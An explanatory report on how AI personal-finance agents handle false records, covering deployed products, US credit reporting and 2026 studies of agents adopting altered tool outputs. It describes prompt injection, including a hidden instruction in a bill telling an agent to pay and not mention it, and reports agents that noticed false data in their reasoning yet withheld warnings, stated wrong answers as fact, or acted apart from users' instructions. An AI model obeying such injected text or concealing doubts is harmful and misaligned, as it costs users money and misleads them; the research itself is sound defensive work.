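# How AI agents can detect and handle false personal financial records

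## Which financial records do AI agents act on, and how can they be false?

An AI agent is a language model that retrieves information and takes actions through software tools on a user's behalf. In personal finance, that information is mostly records, such as bank balances, card payments, car loan balances and credit report entries. In 2026, several companies connected language models to these records for ordinary customers, and some also offer agents that can buy things, request refunds or log in to websites. These agents have access only to records of loans and payments, not to the loans and payments themselves. When a record is false, the agent's advice or payment can be wrong even if the model's reasoning is correct.

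The longest-running evidence about false financial records comes from credit reporting, the business of compiling people's borrowing histories and selling them to lenders. Most of this evidence is American, and none of it tests AI agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. Most experiments that feed false data directly to agents date from 2025 and 2026.

### From a request to an action

Suppose Ana, who lives in the United States, asks her agent to prepare her finances for a mortgage application. The language model receives her request as text, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. A tool is a program that the model can start by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names the program and supplies the values it needs. One tool might fetch transactions from Ana's bank, and another might send a payment.

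The model writes a call, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. The model then works out the next step, perhaps by totalling Ana's monthly debts and comparing them with her income, and either makes another call or answers. A long task can repeat these steps many times. The agent may also save a note to its memory, which stores information from one session for use in later ones. Months later, that note can enter the model's input in the same form as a bank balance the agent has just retrieved.

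A genuine debt, a clerical mistake and a forgery can look exactly alike once a tool has returned them. An agent might be able to tell them apart by their provenance, meaning where each record came from and through which channel it reached the agent, but only some tools supply this information.

Ana's agent lists her debts, including one of $1,840 in collection. This means the original creditor has given up on ordinary billing and passed or sold the debt to a firm that specialises in recovering unpaid money. Ana does not recognise it. The agent could pay it, prepare a formal complaint, leave it alone or ask her for more details. Paying might clear a real debt, or it might give $1,840 to someone she owes nothing. Leaving it alone is harmless if the debt exists only in the agent's output, but if the lender finds it too, it could refuse her the mortgage.

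### What deployed agents may read and do

ChatGPT's finance feature is a well-documented example. OpenAI released it as a preview to US Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026 and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in June. Users link accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that carries data between banks and apps. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Free US users now have the feature too, according to a more recent OpenAI help page, and users can separately connect credit report data from Experian, a company that compiles such reports. A debt like Ana's is most likely to show up through the Experian connection, because she has never paid anything towards it and so it doesn't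 appear in her bank transactions.

ChatGPT can save details a user mentions, such as a savings goal or a loan from her parents, as "financial memories" for later conversations about money. When she disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Information about the account in past conversations stays until she deletes those conversations, and she has to remove financial memories separately, on the Finances page.

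An agent can also give a wrong answer when the records are correct, as in an example on OpenAI's launch page. In a sample savings plan, ChatGPT reports about $1,620 of spending on dining and drinks between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. It proposes a cap of $450 a month and expects the cap to save $150 to $250, but on those figures the saving is about $50. A user who gets a strange number from an agent therefore can't tell from the number alone whether a false record caused it. OpenAI measured the quality of such answers on an internal benchmark developed with finance professionals, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100. OpenAI doesn't mention any cases with false records in its description of the benchmark.

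Since August 2026, UK users of Experian's app inside ChatGPT have been able to see their credit score, its history and the factors behind it in a small window within the chat. According to Experian (2026), the model has no access to the score and does not use it in its answers, and users who want their full report have to go to Experian's own app or website. This design prevents the agent from acting on a false score, but also from detecting one.

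Anthropic's Claude has a feature comparable to OpenAI's. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) describes both as tools that examine a user's bank accounts in detail, with different privacy settings. Businesses also use agents to talk to customers. *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that can ask a customer for permission to connect their bank account during a conversation about refinancing a loan.

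All of these mainly read records, but Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, also act on a user's behalf. The Japanese edition of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. By December, Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026), and users could watch, stop or redirect the work. OpenAI already advertises uses that involve acting on financial records. The examples in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include a Dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that finds a recently purchased television on sale for less and starts a refund request once the user approves.

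Dots can also pay for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which reached US Pro subscribers in November and Plus subscribers in December. The wallet charges the user's card through a payment token that stands in for the card number. For now, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users will later be able to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits and categories they set in advance. Steele also notes that Meta's personal agent, Muse, can shop, although Amazon moved almost immediately to block it from its site.

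Approval steps like these are valuable because they let a person stop the agent before it spends money, but they don't check the record that prompted the purchase. Automated safeguards seem to have the same limit. In two of its products for work and coding, OpenAI offers a setting that can require approval before consequential actions, plus automated review of tool calls that may be unsafe or unauthorised. A payment on a false debt may look both safe and authorised, so this review could miss it.

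Robinhood, a US brokerage, contains the damage with special accounts for agents, which keep the agent's funds apart from the customer's other money, set limits and include a kill switch. The customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

Some people instead give an agent their bank password. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major US banks had detected unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and log-in details but against the bank's rules. Mills gave the same explanation in an interview in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Sources also told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that banks struggle to tell whether an agent has a customer's authority.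 The report relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no counts, so it shows that the practice exists but little about its scale. Morgan Stanley, which Mills's sources say has begun to block outside agents, denied having seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

Mills found that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. This limits what an agent can do when it mistakes a false record for a true one. An agent with Ana's password might pay the $1,840 itself, while a read-only agent can at worst advise her to pay it, though she may well take that advice.

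### How a debt gets into a credit report

A credit bureau is a company that compiles records of people's borrowing and sells reports on them. The three large ones in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. They take no part in the loans they report on. They get their information from furnishers, which are the lenders, debt collectors and other businesses that send them records, typically in monthly batches.

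The basic unit is the account record, which lists the creditor, account type, opening date, balance and whether the borrower has paid on time. It also includes details that identify the borrower, such as a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, which US authorities issue to individuals and lenders commonly use to identify them. The bureau compares these details with the ones it already holds to decide which file the record belongs in. Later, when a mortgage lender asks about Ana, the bureau makes a similar comparison to find the file that fits the details on her application.

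Ana supplies none of this herself. If she thinks a record is wrong, she can file a dispute, which is a formal request that the bureau or the furnisher investigate and correct it. Her agent can help her write the dispute, but it cannot edit the bureau's file.

### Mistakes, plants and hidden instructions

An erroneous record is unintentionally false, for example because a clerk mistyped an amount or a collector's database is missing a payment. A planted record is a false record that someone introduced on purpose, such as an invented debt that a fraudster hopes Ana will pay.

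A clerical error and a planted record may look the same to Ana. Clerical errors happen without regard to the checks that an agent runs, so some leave obvious traces, such as a closing date before the opening date or the same debt listed twice. Someone who plants a record, however, can choose its details with those checks in mind. An amount of $1,840 is large enough to be worth stealing and small enough to be plausible, and a careful fraudster would pair it with a believable creditor and a sensible date. A method that catches most clerical errors may therefore catch a smaller share of planted records.

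A record counts as planted if someone deliberately made it false, even if an honest business reported it. If a thief opens a credit card in Ana's name and never pays, the card company will report the unpaid balance in good faith. The account exists and the balance is right, but the account isn't Ana's. The thief deliberately made it look like hers, so the record is planted.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in data that an agent reads. Callsign, a company that sells fraud defences to banks, cites tests by researchers at the security firm Zscaler in which such instructions got four of 26 AI models to make payments. One of Ana's bills might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to pay at once and not mention the payment.

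A planted record can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. If the record lists an unpaid debt of $1,840, an agent preparing someone's finances for a mortgage would deal with it as part of that task. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss this record. An attacker can also combine the two methods by inventing a debt as the reason for a payment and adding a hidden sentence that urges the agent to pay quickly.

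### Four points of entry

Between the original event and the agent's answer, a record passes through several hands, and it can become false at four points: at the original source, when someone matches it to a person, in the tool that returns it, and in the agent's memory. Either a mistake or a plant is possible at each. Ana's $1,840 could have arisen in any of these ways:

| Point of entry | As a mistake | As a plant |
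|---|---|---|
| Original source | The collector lists a debt that Ana has already paid | A thief opens an account in Ana's name and leaves it unpaid |
| Matching to a person | The bureau puts another woman's debt in Ana's file | Someone borrows under an invented name with Ana's Social Security number, and the debt lands in her file |
| Tool | The tool drops a decimal point, and $18.40 becomes $1,840 | A malicious app returns a debt that no bureau holds |
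| Agent's memory | The agent saves her brother's debt as hers | Text in an email leads the agent to save a false note about a debt |

A falsehood in the original source is hard to detect because later records copy it. If the collector's ledger is wrong, the bureau's file, the tool's output and the agent's saved note will all show the same $1,840. Their agreement adds no evidence because they all derive from that ledger. Data connections do not solve this problem. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, writes that the company's connections ground answers "in someone's actual accounts and cash flow", but they supply only the institution's records, which can be wrong.

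Matching can attach a debt to the wrong person even when every other detail is right. A credit file that contains records of more than one person is called a mixed file. If an agent asked the collector whether the $1,840 debt existed, the collector would truthfully say yes, and the agent might wrongly conclude that Ana owed it. Fraudsters can exploit the same step with a synthetic identity, an invented person usually assembled from real and false identifying details. If one of the real details is Ana's Social Security number, some of the invented person's borrowing may end up attached to her.

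The tools agents use to collect records add new problems to the old ones in credit reporting. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that an earlier OpenAI agent could collect information from connected apps such as Gmail, from interfaces that let one program request data from another, and from websites where the user had logged in. The model reads text from each of these sources, and each can introduce different errors. A data connection may return an old copy of a record. Software that categorizes transactions, as ChatGPT's finance feature does, could label a transfer between Ana's own accounts as spending. Email deserves particular suspicion. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses so that users can forward messages to them, and Ana could unknowingly forward a forged collection letter.

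An agent's memory can keep false information after its source is gone. OpenAI describes financial memories as details that users share, so a false one in that product most likely comes from the user. Ana might say she thinks she owes a collector $1,840, and her agent could carelessly save the debt as a fact. If the bureau later deletes its record of the debt, the saved memory doesn't change, and her agent could keep budgeting for a debt that no longer appears anywhere else.

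Where a false debt enters affects whether the mortgage lender sees it. The lender gets its credit report from the bureaus and receives nothing from Ana's agent unless she passes it on. A false debt that comes from the collector or from bad matching will therefore probably reach the lender, even if the agent makes no mistakes. A false debt that exists only in a tool's output or the agent's memory won't reach the lender unless Ana passes it on, but she might pay it or put off an application that would have succeeded.

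The record may also be accurate. Collectors often buy debts from other companies, so Ana may not recognize the name on the record even if the debt began as a dentist's bill that she missed when she moved house. Her bank transactions show no payment to the collector, which fits an invented debt and an unpaid real one equally well.

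## Do AI agents notice when a record they retrieve is false?

Suppose a faulty tool turns Ana's debt of $18.40 into $1,840, while the credit bureau's file still shows the right amount. Her agent might notice that the amount looks wrong, and it might check by fetching the record again or looking up the debt another way. It recovers only if it ends up with the right figure. An agent can do one of these without the others. It may remark that an amount looks odd and report it anyway, or check the amount and get the same wrong figure back. It may also get the right figure from a routine second query without noticing any error.

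Agents notice a failure much more often when the tool reports one. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks. The agents treated 91.3% of faults as a problem when a tool returned an explicit error message, and 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong, which suggests that some of the 58.8% was general suspicion that happened to be right. A false debt normally arrives in the usual format with no error message, so the 58.8% rate is more relevant to Ana.

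### False answers from a correct table

The ToxicBench benchmark tracks an agent from when it reads a false tool output to its final answer. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents questions about small invented tables of sales, advertising campaigns, stock levels and clinics, none with more than 12 rows. A proxy program between the tool and the agent runs the tool on the original table, alters the result and passes on only the altered version. The table never changes, so an agent that checks the rows can still find the right answer.

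In one task, the agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The right answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the proxy swaps the labels, so the agent reads that Store A made $450,000. Checking whether the amount is plausible won't expose the error, because the amount is right and only the store is wrong. A mixed credit file contains the same kind of error, because it attaches a real debt to the wrong person.

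Some of the alterations change numbers. The proxy can scale a total or an average, reverse the sign of a change, invert a ratio, use the wrong denominator, leave out a filter or convert units wrongly. Others change what a number refers to. The proxy can swap names, exchange a trial's treatment and control groups, mix up the meanings of two columns, supply an outdated description of the data or retrieve only evidence that supports a wrong conclusion. None of the alterations contains an instruction to the agent, so they are not prompt injection.

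Tao and Yin tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B in LangGraph, smolagents and AutoGen, three software frameworks that let a model call tools in a loop. They used a fourth framework, DA-Agent, for only some of the GPT tasks. They counted an agent as noticing only if it identified a specific problem in its final answer, and as checking only if it made a new tool call that produced relevant evidence. A vague remark that a result "may need verification" counted as neither. They counted an agent as recovering if it gave the right answer after noticing or checking.

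The largest comparison gave the GPT model 118 tasks, once with correct tool outputs and once with the proxy switched on:

| Framework | Right answers, correct data | Right answers, altered data | Accepted the false answer without noticing or checking | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

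The last two columns cover only the runs in which an altered output reached the agent. That happened in 74% to 86% of runs, because agents sometimes made no tool call that the proxy could alter. The success rates on altered data therefore somewhat overstate how well the agents handle it.

False records affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, its average success rate across the three frameworks fell from 99% to 78%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 99% to 49% and Qwen's from 86% to 53%. On 24 tasks about labels and meanings, Claude's rate fell from 94% to 85%, while the other two models' rates fell from 100% to about two-thirds.

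The agents often failed to recheck the data when they most needed to. Averaged across models and frameworks, they made a relevant check in about a fifth of runs with a scaled total or a swapped label, but in two-thirds of runs with an outdated description of the data.

The agents hardly ever told the user about a problem, even when they solved it. Two human annotators read 77 runs in which altered data had reached the agent, most of them from setups with a built-in second attempt. They found that the agent made a relevant check in 64 runs and recovered in 60, but only one answer pointed out a specific problem. If Ana's agent behaved this way, it might give her the right figure without telling her that one of its tools had returned a wrong one.

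### Why a second attempt helps only sometimes

Tao and Yin tested whether telling an agent to verify its work helps more than letting it try again. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on the same 118 tasks in four ways. When there were two runs, they counted the second answer.

| Method | What happens | Right answers, altered data | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The agent answers once | 89% | 17 seconds |
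| Plain second attempt | The agent starts again without seeing its first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Instruction to verify | A second run gets the first answer as an untrusted claim and checks it against the source data | 90% | 34 seconds |
| General checklist | As above, but both runs also get a list of things to check, such as units, filters, names and dates | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain second attempt did best, but this doesn't mean the agent spotted the error. In this experiment the proxy altered only the first output it could, so the agent was usually reading correct data by the second attempt.

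The instruction to verify may have done poorly partly because of a scoring error. On a separate sample of 20 tasks, the scoring program gave this method 80%, while human annotators gave it 100%, the same as the plain second attempt. The experiment gives no sign that telling an agent to verify helps more than a retry, but it doesn't show that the instruction does harm.

Tao and Yin then let the proxy alter later outputs too, each with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned altered data. Each of the other 23 runs included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring program could find the correct answer in the evidence from only one of the 23. So in most of the 101 runs, the agent probably had no good evidence to ignore.

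A more tightly controlled experiment used 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. For each question, the agent first received a false figure, and all 24 answers repeated it. The agent was then given either the correct figure or the same false one, and in each case it tried the question twice from scratch and twice by reviewing its earlier work. With the correct figure, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews were right. With the false figure, none of the 96 attempts and reviews were right.

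The agents could have worked around the false figure. For example, when the tool returned a false average, they could have requested the sum and the count, which the proxy did not alter, and divided the sum by the count. None of the 96 attempts with false data completed such a query, even though the instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. The setup may have discouraged exploration, since it fixed the first tool call and limited each attempt to six model requests.

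These results suggest that a retry would help Ana's agent with a passing fault, such as a tool that drops a decimal point once. It would not help with a collector's false ledger, which will return $1,840 every time her agent queries it. ToxicBench can't show how much a separate source would help with a false ledger, because every check used the same tables as the original answer.

### Doubts that never reach the user

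In Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the false outputs were persistent, so an agent that called the same tool again got the same false content. The study covered 14 models, most of them small or mid-sized, and three kinds of tool:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. The experimenters rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one.
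- **Sub-agent.** Agents summarised papers and novels with help from a second model that read each document for them. One main claim in that model's report was false.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. Every number in the output was off by between 1% and 100%, and in half the problems it also had the wrong sign.

Yang and colleagues mainly measured the attack success rate, which they call the adoption rate. This is the share of cases in which the false value ended up in the agent's answer. It averaged 68.0% for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor.

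Agents need tools for information they lack, so trusting a tool isn't always a mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore separately analyzed questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool in at least two of three tries. False outputs still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for the code executor. For example, all 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results.

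Agents accepted absurd values less often than plausible ones. When search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still repeated it in 12.6% of cases. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of false results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign.

Some models give a false answer even though their written reasoning shows that they found the problem. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in arithmetic runs that ended with the false number. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of its runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger one in 12 of 173. Some of the conflicts were remarks about rounding or formatting rather than real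 doubts about the number, so the presence of the correct value is stronger evidence that a model had found the problem.

Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained a false value included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of those warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. A developer who reads an agent's reasoning might therefore see doubts that don't appear in the answer to the user.

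Yang and colleagues also tried several remedies. On six of the models, they added one of three instructions to the prompt: compare tool outputs with your own knowledge, verify conflicting outputs with more tool calls, or disclose conflicts to the user. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
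| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare helped most with search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct outputs. Their accuracy with correct data fell from 94.2% to 90.9% in search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent. The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy, so it is the better default, although agents that followed it still repeated most of the false search answers.

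Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced the rate from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training had little effect. The most successful method rewarded models for preferring answers that resisted false outputs. It reduced the rate by at most 4.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy on correct data by 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues could also tell correct from false outputs almost perfectly from three models' internal activity, but when they altered that activity to make the models more resistant, the results varied from model to model. Altering it too strongly reduced accuracy even when the tool was right.

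### Advice from manipulated financial data

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), which concerns investment advice, is the closest of these experiments to personal finance. It replayed 23-round conversations with ten investors, using seven models. In each round, the agent looked up market data and news and recommended three to five of ten stocks. Each conversation ran once with correct data and once with manipulated data.

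The manipulation reversed each stock's 1-to-5 risk score, so Tesla went from the riskiest score to the safest. It also adjusted figures such as volatility to match and added headlines that presented risky stocks as safe. With this data, agents recommended at least one stock too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of rounds, depending on the model.

That range overstates the effect of the manipulation, because agents made unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of rounds even with correct data. Agents had only ten stocks to choose from, and one risky stock made a whole list count as unsuitable. Manipulation made the advice worse for every model by a measure that also included how far each recommendation exceeded the investor's limit, Wu and colleagues found.

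A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, because it compares recommendations with expert rankings that ignore how much risk a particular investor wants. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score fell from 0.744 to 0.723, where 1 is a perfect match with those rankings. A company that relied on a general quality score could easily miss this kind of failure.

In 1,563 rounds with manipulated data, Wu and colleagues found no answer that explicitly questioned the data's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the reversed scores in about five of its 230 rounds but still used the tool's figures.

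A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, extends the experiment to eight models and finds that recognising the manipulation does not improve the advice. One check compared the tool's data with the model's existing knowledge of the stocks. It flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of rounds on a frontier model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. Asking the agent to verify its own work also failed, because the agent relied on the same manipulated data again. Manipulating only the current round's data produced 95% of the unsuitable recommendations, so false notes in the agent's memory were not the main cause.

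Subtler manipulation was also harder to detect. A simple monitor that compared risk scores with reference values caught every full reversal. It missed one-point changes, which still shifted the recommendations 61% as much as the full attack, and it missed misleading headlines because they contained no false numbers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a safe system needs to test its recommendations against data the agent cannot influence. By the same reasoning, a warning about Ana's debt would need to change what her agent is allowed to do, for instance by holding back a payment, because adding the warning to the text the model reads may not be enough.

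### Checkers that read the same text

A second model could check the first one's work, but it often has no more information than the first. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. Its tools worked properly, but the formatters, the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model, described the results badly. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched 20 and the formatter wrote "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772.

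The same fault in a bank connection could lead an agent to a false conclusion from accurate records. Suppose a tool fetches Ana's 50 latest transactions, but its formatter writes only that it found 50 transactions. If she paid the collector a year ago, the payment may be too old to appear in the list, and her agent might tell her that she never paid.

Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tool results in a misleading and a clear wording, for 1,200 runs in all. The table shows how often the agents made claims that the evidence didn't support:

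| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Clear labels hardly helped agents tell document numbers from page scan numbers. Nearly every document number in the archive was also a valid number for an unrelated page scan, so an agent that confused them could cite the wrong page without getting an error. Jeffries recommends that software enforce the distinction instead of leaving it to the model.

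Other models then judged whether the tool output supported a set of false answers. For the partial searches, incomplete lists and estimates, they accepted the false answers all 90 times when the output's wording was misleading and rejected them all 90 times when it was clear. The models had judged the answers faithfully against the text they were given, so their errors came from its misleading wording.

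Jeffries also tried to make the checkers work with the misleading wording, testing them on 46 false answers that agents had written. Asking the checkers whether an answer was correct, instead of whether it was supported, made no real difference, and they accepted false answers in 90 of 92 verdicts. When they were asked the same question and also given the missing facts, they accepted none. When they were given those facts but asked whether the answer was supported, they still accepted 56 of 92. A useful checker for Ana's agent would therefore need both information that the agent lacked and an instruction to use it.

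The experiment doesn't measure how common bad formatters are, because it covers one archive and Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble. The agents also had to answer from a single tool output, whereas a deployed agent could search again. The clear wording sometimes included instructions about what not to claim, which may explain part of the improvement.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. The agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused access outright, but when it returned partial data, they stated a wrong answer as fact in up to 38% of runs. A monitor that checked the agents' work against the tools' structured outputs reduced such answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs overall. The monitor would probably be less effective against a false debt record, because the tool's output would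 appear to confirm the debt.

### Records that the model knows nothing about

None of these experiments used real consumer files, and agents may find a false private debt harder to doubt than the false facts tested, because they seem to resist falsehoods better when they already know something about the subject. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results in 59.7% of cases when the question was about a fact that never changes, and in 76.6% when the fact changes quickly. With the sub-agent, the rate was 24.0% for papers published before the models' training ended and 55.4% for papers published afterwards.

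A model's training data may show that Tesla is a risky stock, but it won't show whether Ana owes a collector $1,840. To check the debt, her agent would have to rely on her other records or on Ana. It may therefore accept a false debt more readily than these attack success rates suggest, although that is an inference.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false outputs, though not with every tool. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still adopted about half of the false search answers on a set of 90 questions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model gave unsuitable advice in the lowest share of rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the highest, perhaps because better models follow their tools' data more faithfully. The models also differed in their training,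 so size may not explain the result.

Making agents more suspicious can cause many false alarms, because most people's records contain many genuine entries. If an agent checked 1,000 records, 50 of them false, and flagged them at the rates Kraishan measured for whole tasks, it would flag about 29 false records and 255 genuine ones. Only about one in ten warnings would be correct. If 500 of the records were false, more than two in three warnings would be correct.

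## How often are credit records wrong?

The share of records that are false partly determines how seriously Ana should take a warning from her agent. Published estimates for credit reports vary widely. US PIRG, a consumer group, reported in 2004 that 79% of the reports it surveyed contained a mistake, while a 1992 study for the credit reporting industry implied that errors had caused only 0.24% of refusals of credit. The 1992 figure is low partly because only 8% of people who were refused credit asked to see their reports, and the calculation counted the other 92% as having correct reports.

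The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reviewed these estimates in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The report also contains the FTC's own national study, which involved consumers, credit bureaus and furnishers and remains the most useful starting point.

### How the FTC measured errors

The FTC drew a random sample of people from the databases of the three large bureaus and mailed 28,549 invitations, offering $25 or $75 for taking part. Of the people who received one, 3.9% completed the study. People with low credit scores, which lenders use to predict whether someone will repay a loan, answered less often, so the FTC sent this group extra invitations until the participants' scores roughly matched the national distribution.

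The 1,001 participants then went through these steps:

1. They received their reports from the three bureaus, 2,968 in all, with a guide to reading them.
2. A trained study associate went through the reports with each participant by phone and cleared up misunderstandings, such as an unfamiliar company name on a familiar account.
3. If the participant still thought an entry was wrong, the associate decided whether the error was potentially material, meaning that it concerned information commonly used to calculate credit scores. A late payment or an unknown debt counted, but a misspelled name didn't.
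4. The associate wrote a dispute letter to each bureau concerned, and the participant signed and posted it.
5. At least eight weeks later, the associate obtained new reports and compared them with the originals.
6. FICO, the company behind a widely used credit score, recalculated the score on the original report with only the disputed changes applied. Ordinary events in the meantime, such as a new card balance, therefore could not affect the result.

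| Outcome | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| Bureau changed at least one disputed entry | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7%) |
| Score moved to a better risk tier | 52 (5%) | 65 (2%) |

A risk tier is a band of scores that lenders treat alike, and the FTC used the tiers that FICO published for car loans. In May 2012, the interest rate on a five-year car loan could be as low as 3.7% in the top tier and as high as 17.3% for people with scores between 500 and 589. Most corrections had much smaller effects. Scores rose on 195 reports, by less than ten points on a third of them and by 50 points or more on 32, about 1% of all the reports studied.

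The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry after a dispute. This test is practical, but it can overcount or undercount errors. A bureau must change or delete an entry if the furnisher doesn't confirm it in time, so some of the deleted debts may have been real. A furnisher can also confirm a false entry by checking it against its own inaccurate records.

The bureaus' decisions suggest that such mistakes were common. Participants disputed 177 items with all three bureaus, and for 30.5% of them the bureaus did not all take the same action. If one bureau deleted Ana's $1,840 debt and another kept it, her agent could not tell from the outcomes alone which bureau was right.

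### Why other surveys give different figures

Several other studies also asked people to look for errors, but they recruited different people and used different tests:

| Study | Participants | Who judged the entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2012 | Random sample matched to national credit scores | Participant with trained help, then the bureau | 21% of people had a disputed entry changed |
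| PERC, 2011 | Members of a market research panel | Participant with written guidance, then the bureau | About 5% of reports had a material entry changed |
| Consumer Reports, 2023 | Nationally representative US sample | Participant alone | 11% of those who had ever checked a report had spotted an error |
| Consumer Reports, 2024 | US volunteers | Participant alone | 44% of those who checked a report found an error |
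| Which?, 2024 | Nationally representative British sample | Participant alone | 32% of those who had checked a report in the past five years found an error |

The 44% comes from a survey that Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, ran in February 2024 with the non-profit WorkMoney. Volunteers checked their credit reports and then answered questions about them. People who already suspect a mistake have more reason to take part, and nobody checked whether the reported errors were real. In Consumer Reports' first such survey, in 2021, 34% found an error. The rise doesn't show that credit reports got worse, because WorkMoney joined only in 2024 and recruited its own members by text message. About 35% of the 2024 respondents had household incomes below $20,000.

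The much lower figure of 11% comes from a representative survey that the same organisation ran in October 2023. Its respondents were recalling any report they had ever checked, perhaps years earlier, whereas most of the 2024 volunteers had read theirs within the past month, with instructions on what to look for. The share of Americans who would find something wrong if they looked carefully is therefore probably between 11% and 44%.

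The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In the 2024 survey, 34% of people who checked their reports found incorrect personal information, which could be as minor as a misspelled name or an old address. Only 27% found an error in their debt information. This is close to the 26% of FTC participants who disputed a potentially material error, but the two studies recruited people differently, so the match could be a coincidence. Of the volunteers who found a debt error, 59% reported a debt in collection that they did not recognise, which is Ana's situation.

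The British figures break down in a similar way. In July 2024, the consumer group Which? surveyed 4,193 people, only a quarter of whom had checked their credit report in the past five years. *Credit reports mistakes widespread* reports that 9% of those who had checked found a debt that didn't exist, 8% a wrong address and 7% information about somebody else. An agent concerned with false debts should pay more attention to the 9% than to the headline figure of 32%.

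Recruitment can change the measured error rate even when the method stays almost the same. The FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008) describes a pilot in which 7 of 128 participants (5.5%) had confirmed material errors. In the FTC's later main study, the share was 21%. The pilot had too many people with high credit scores, who tend to have fewer errors, and its small size makes its result uncertain.

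### The industry's lower estimate

A similar problem may explain much of the difference between the FTC's study and an earlier one by the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group. PERC (2011) had 2,338 people examine 3,876 reports in early 2010. The FTC says the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the credit bureaus' trade association, paid for the study, though CDIA describes it as independent.

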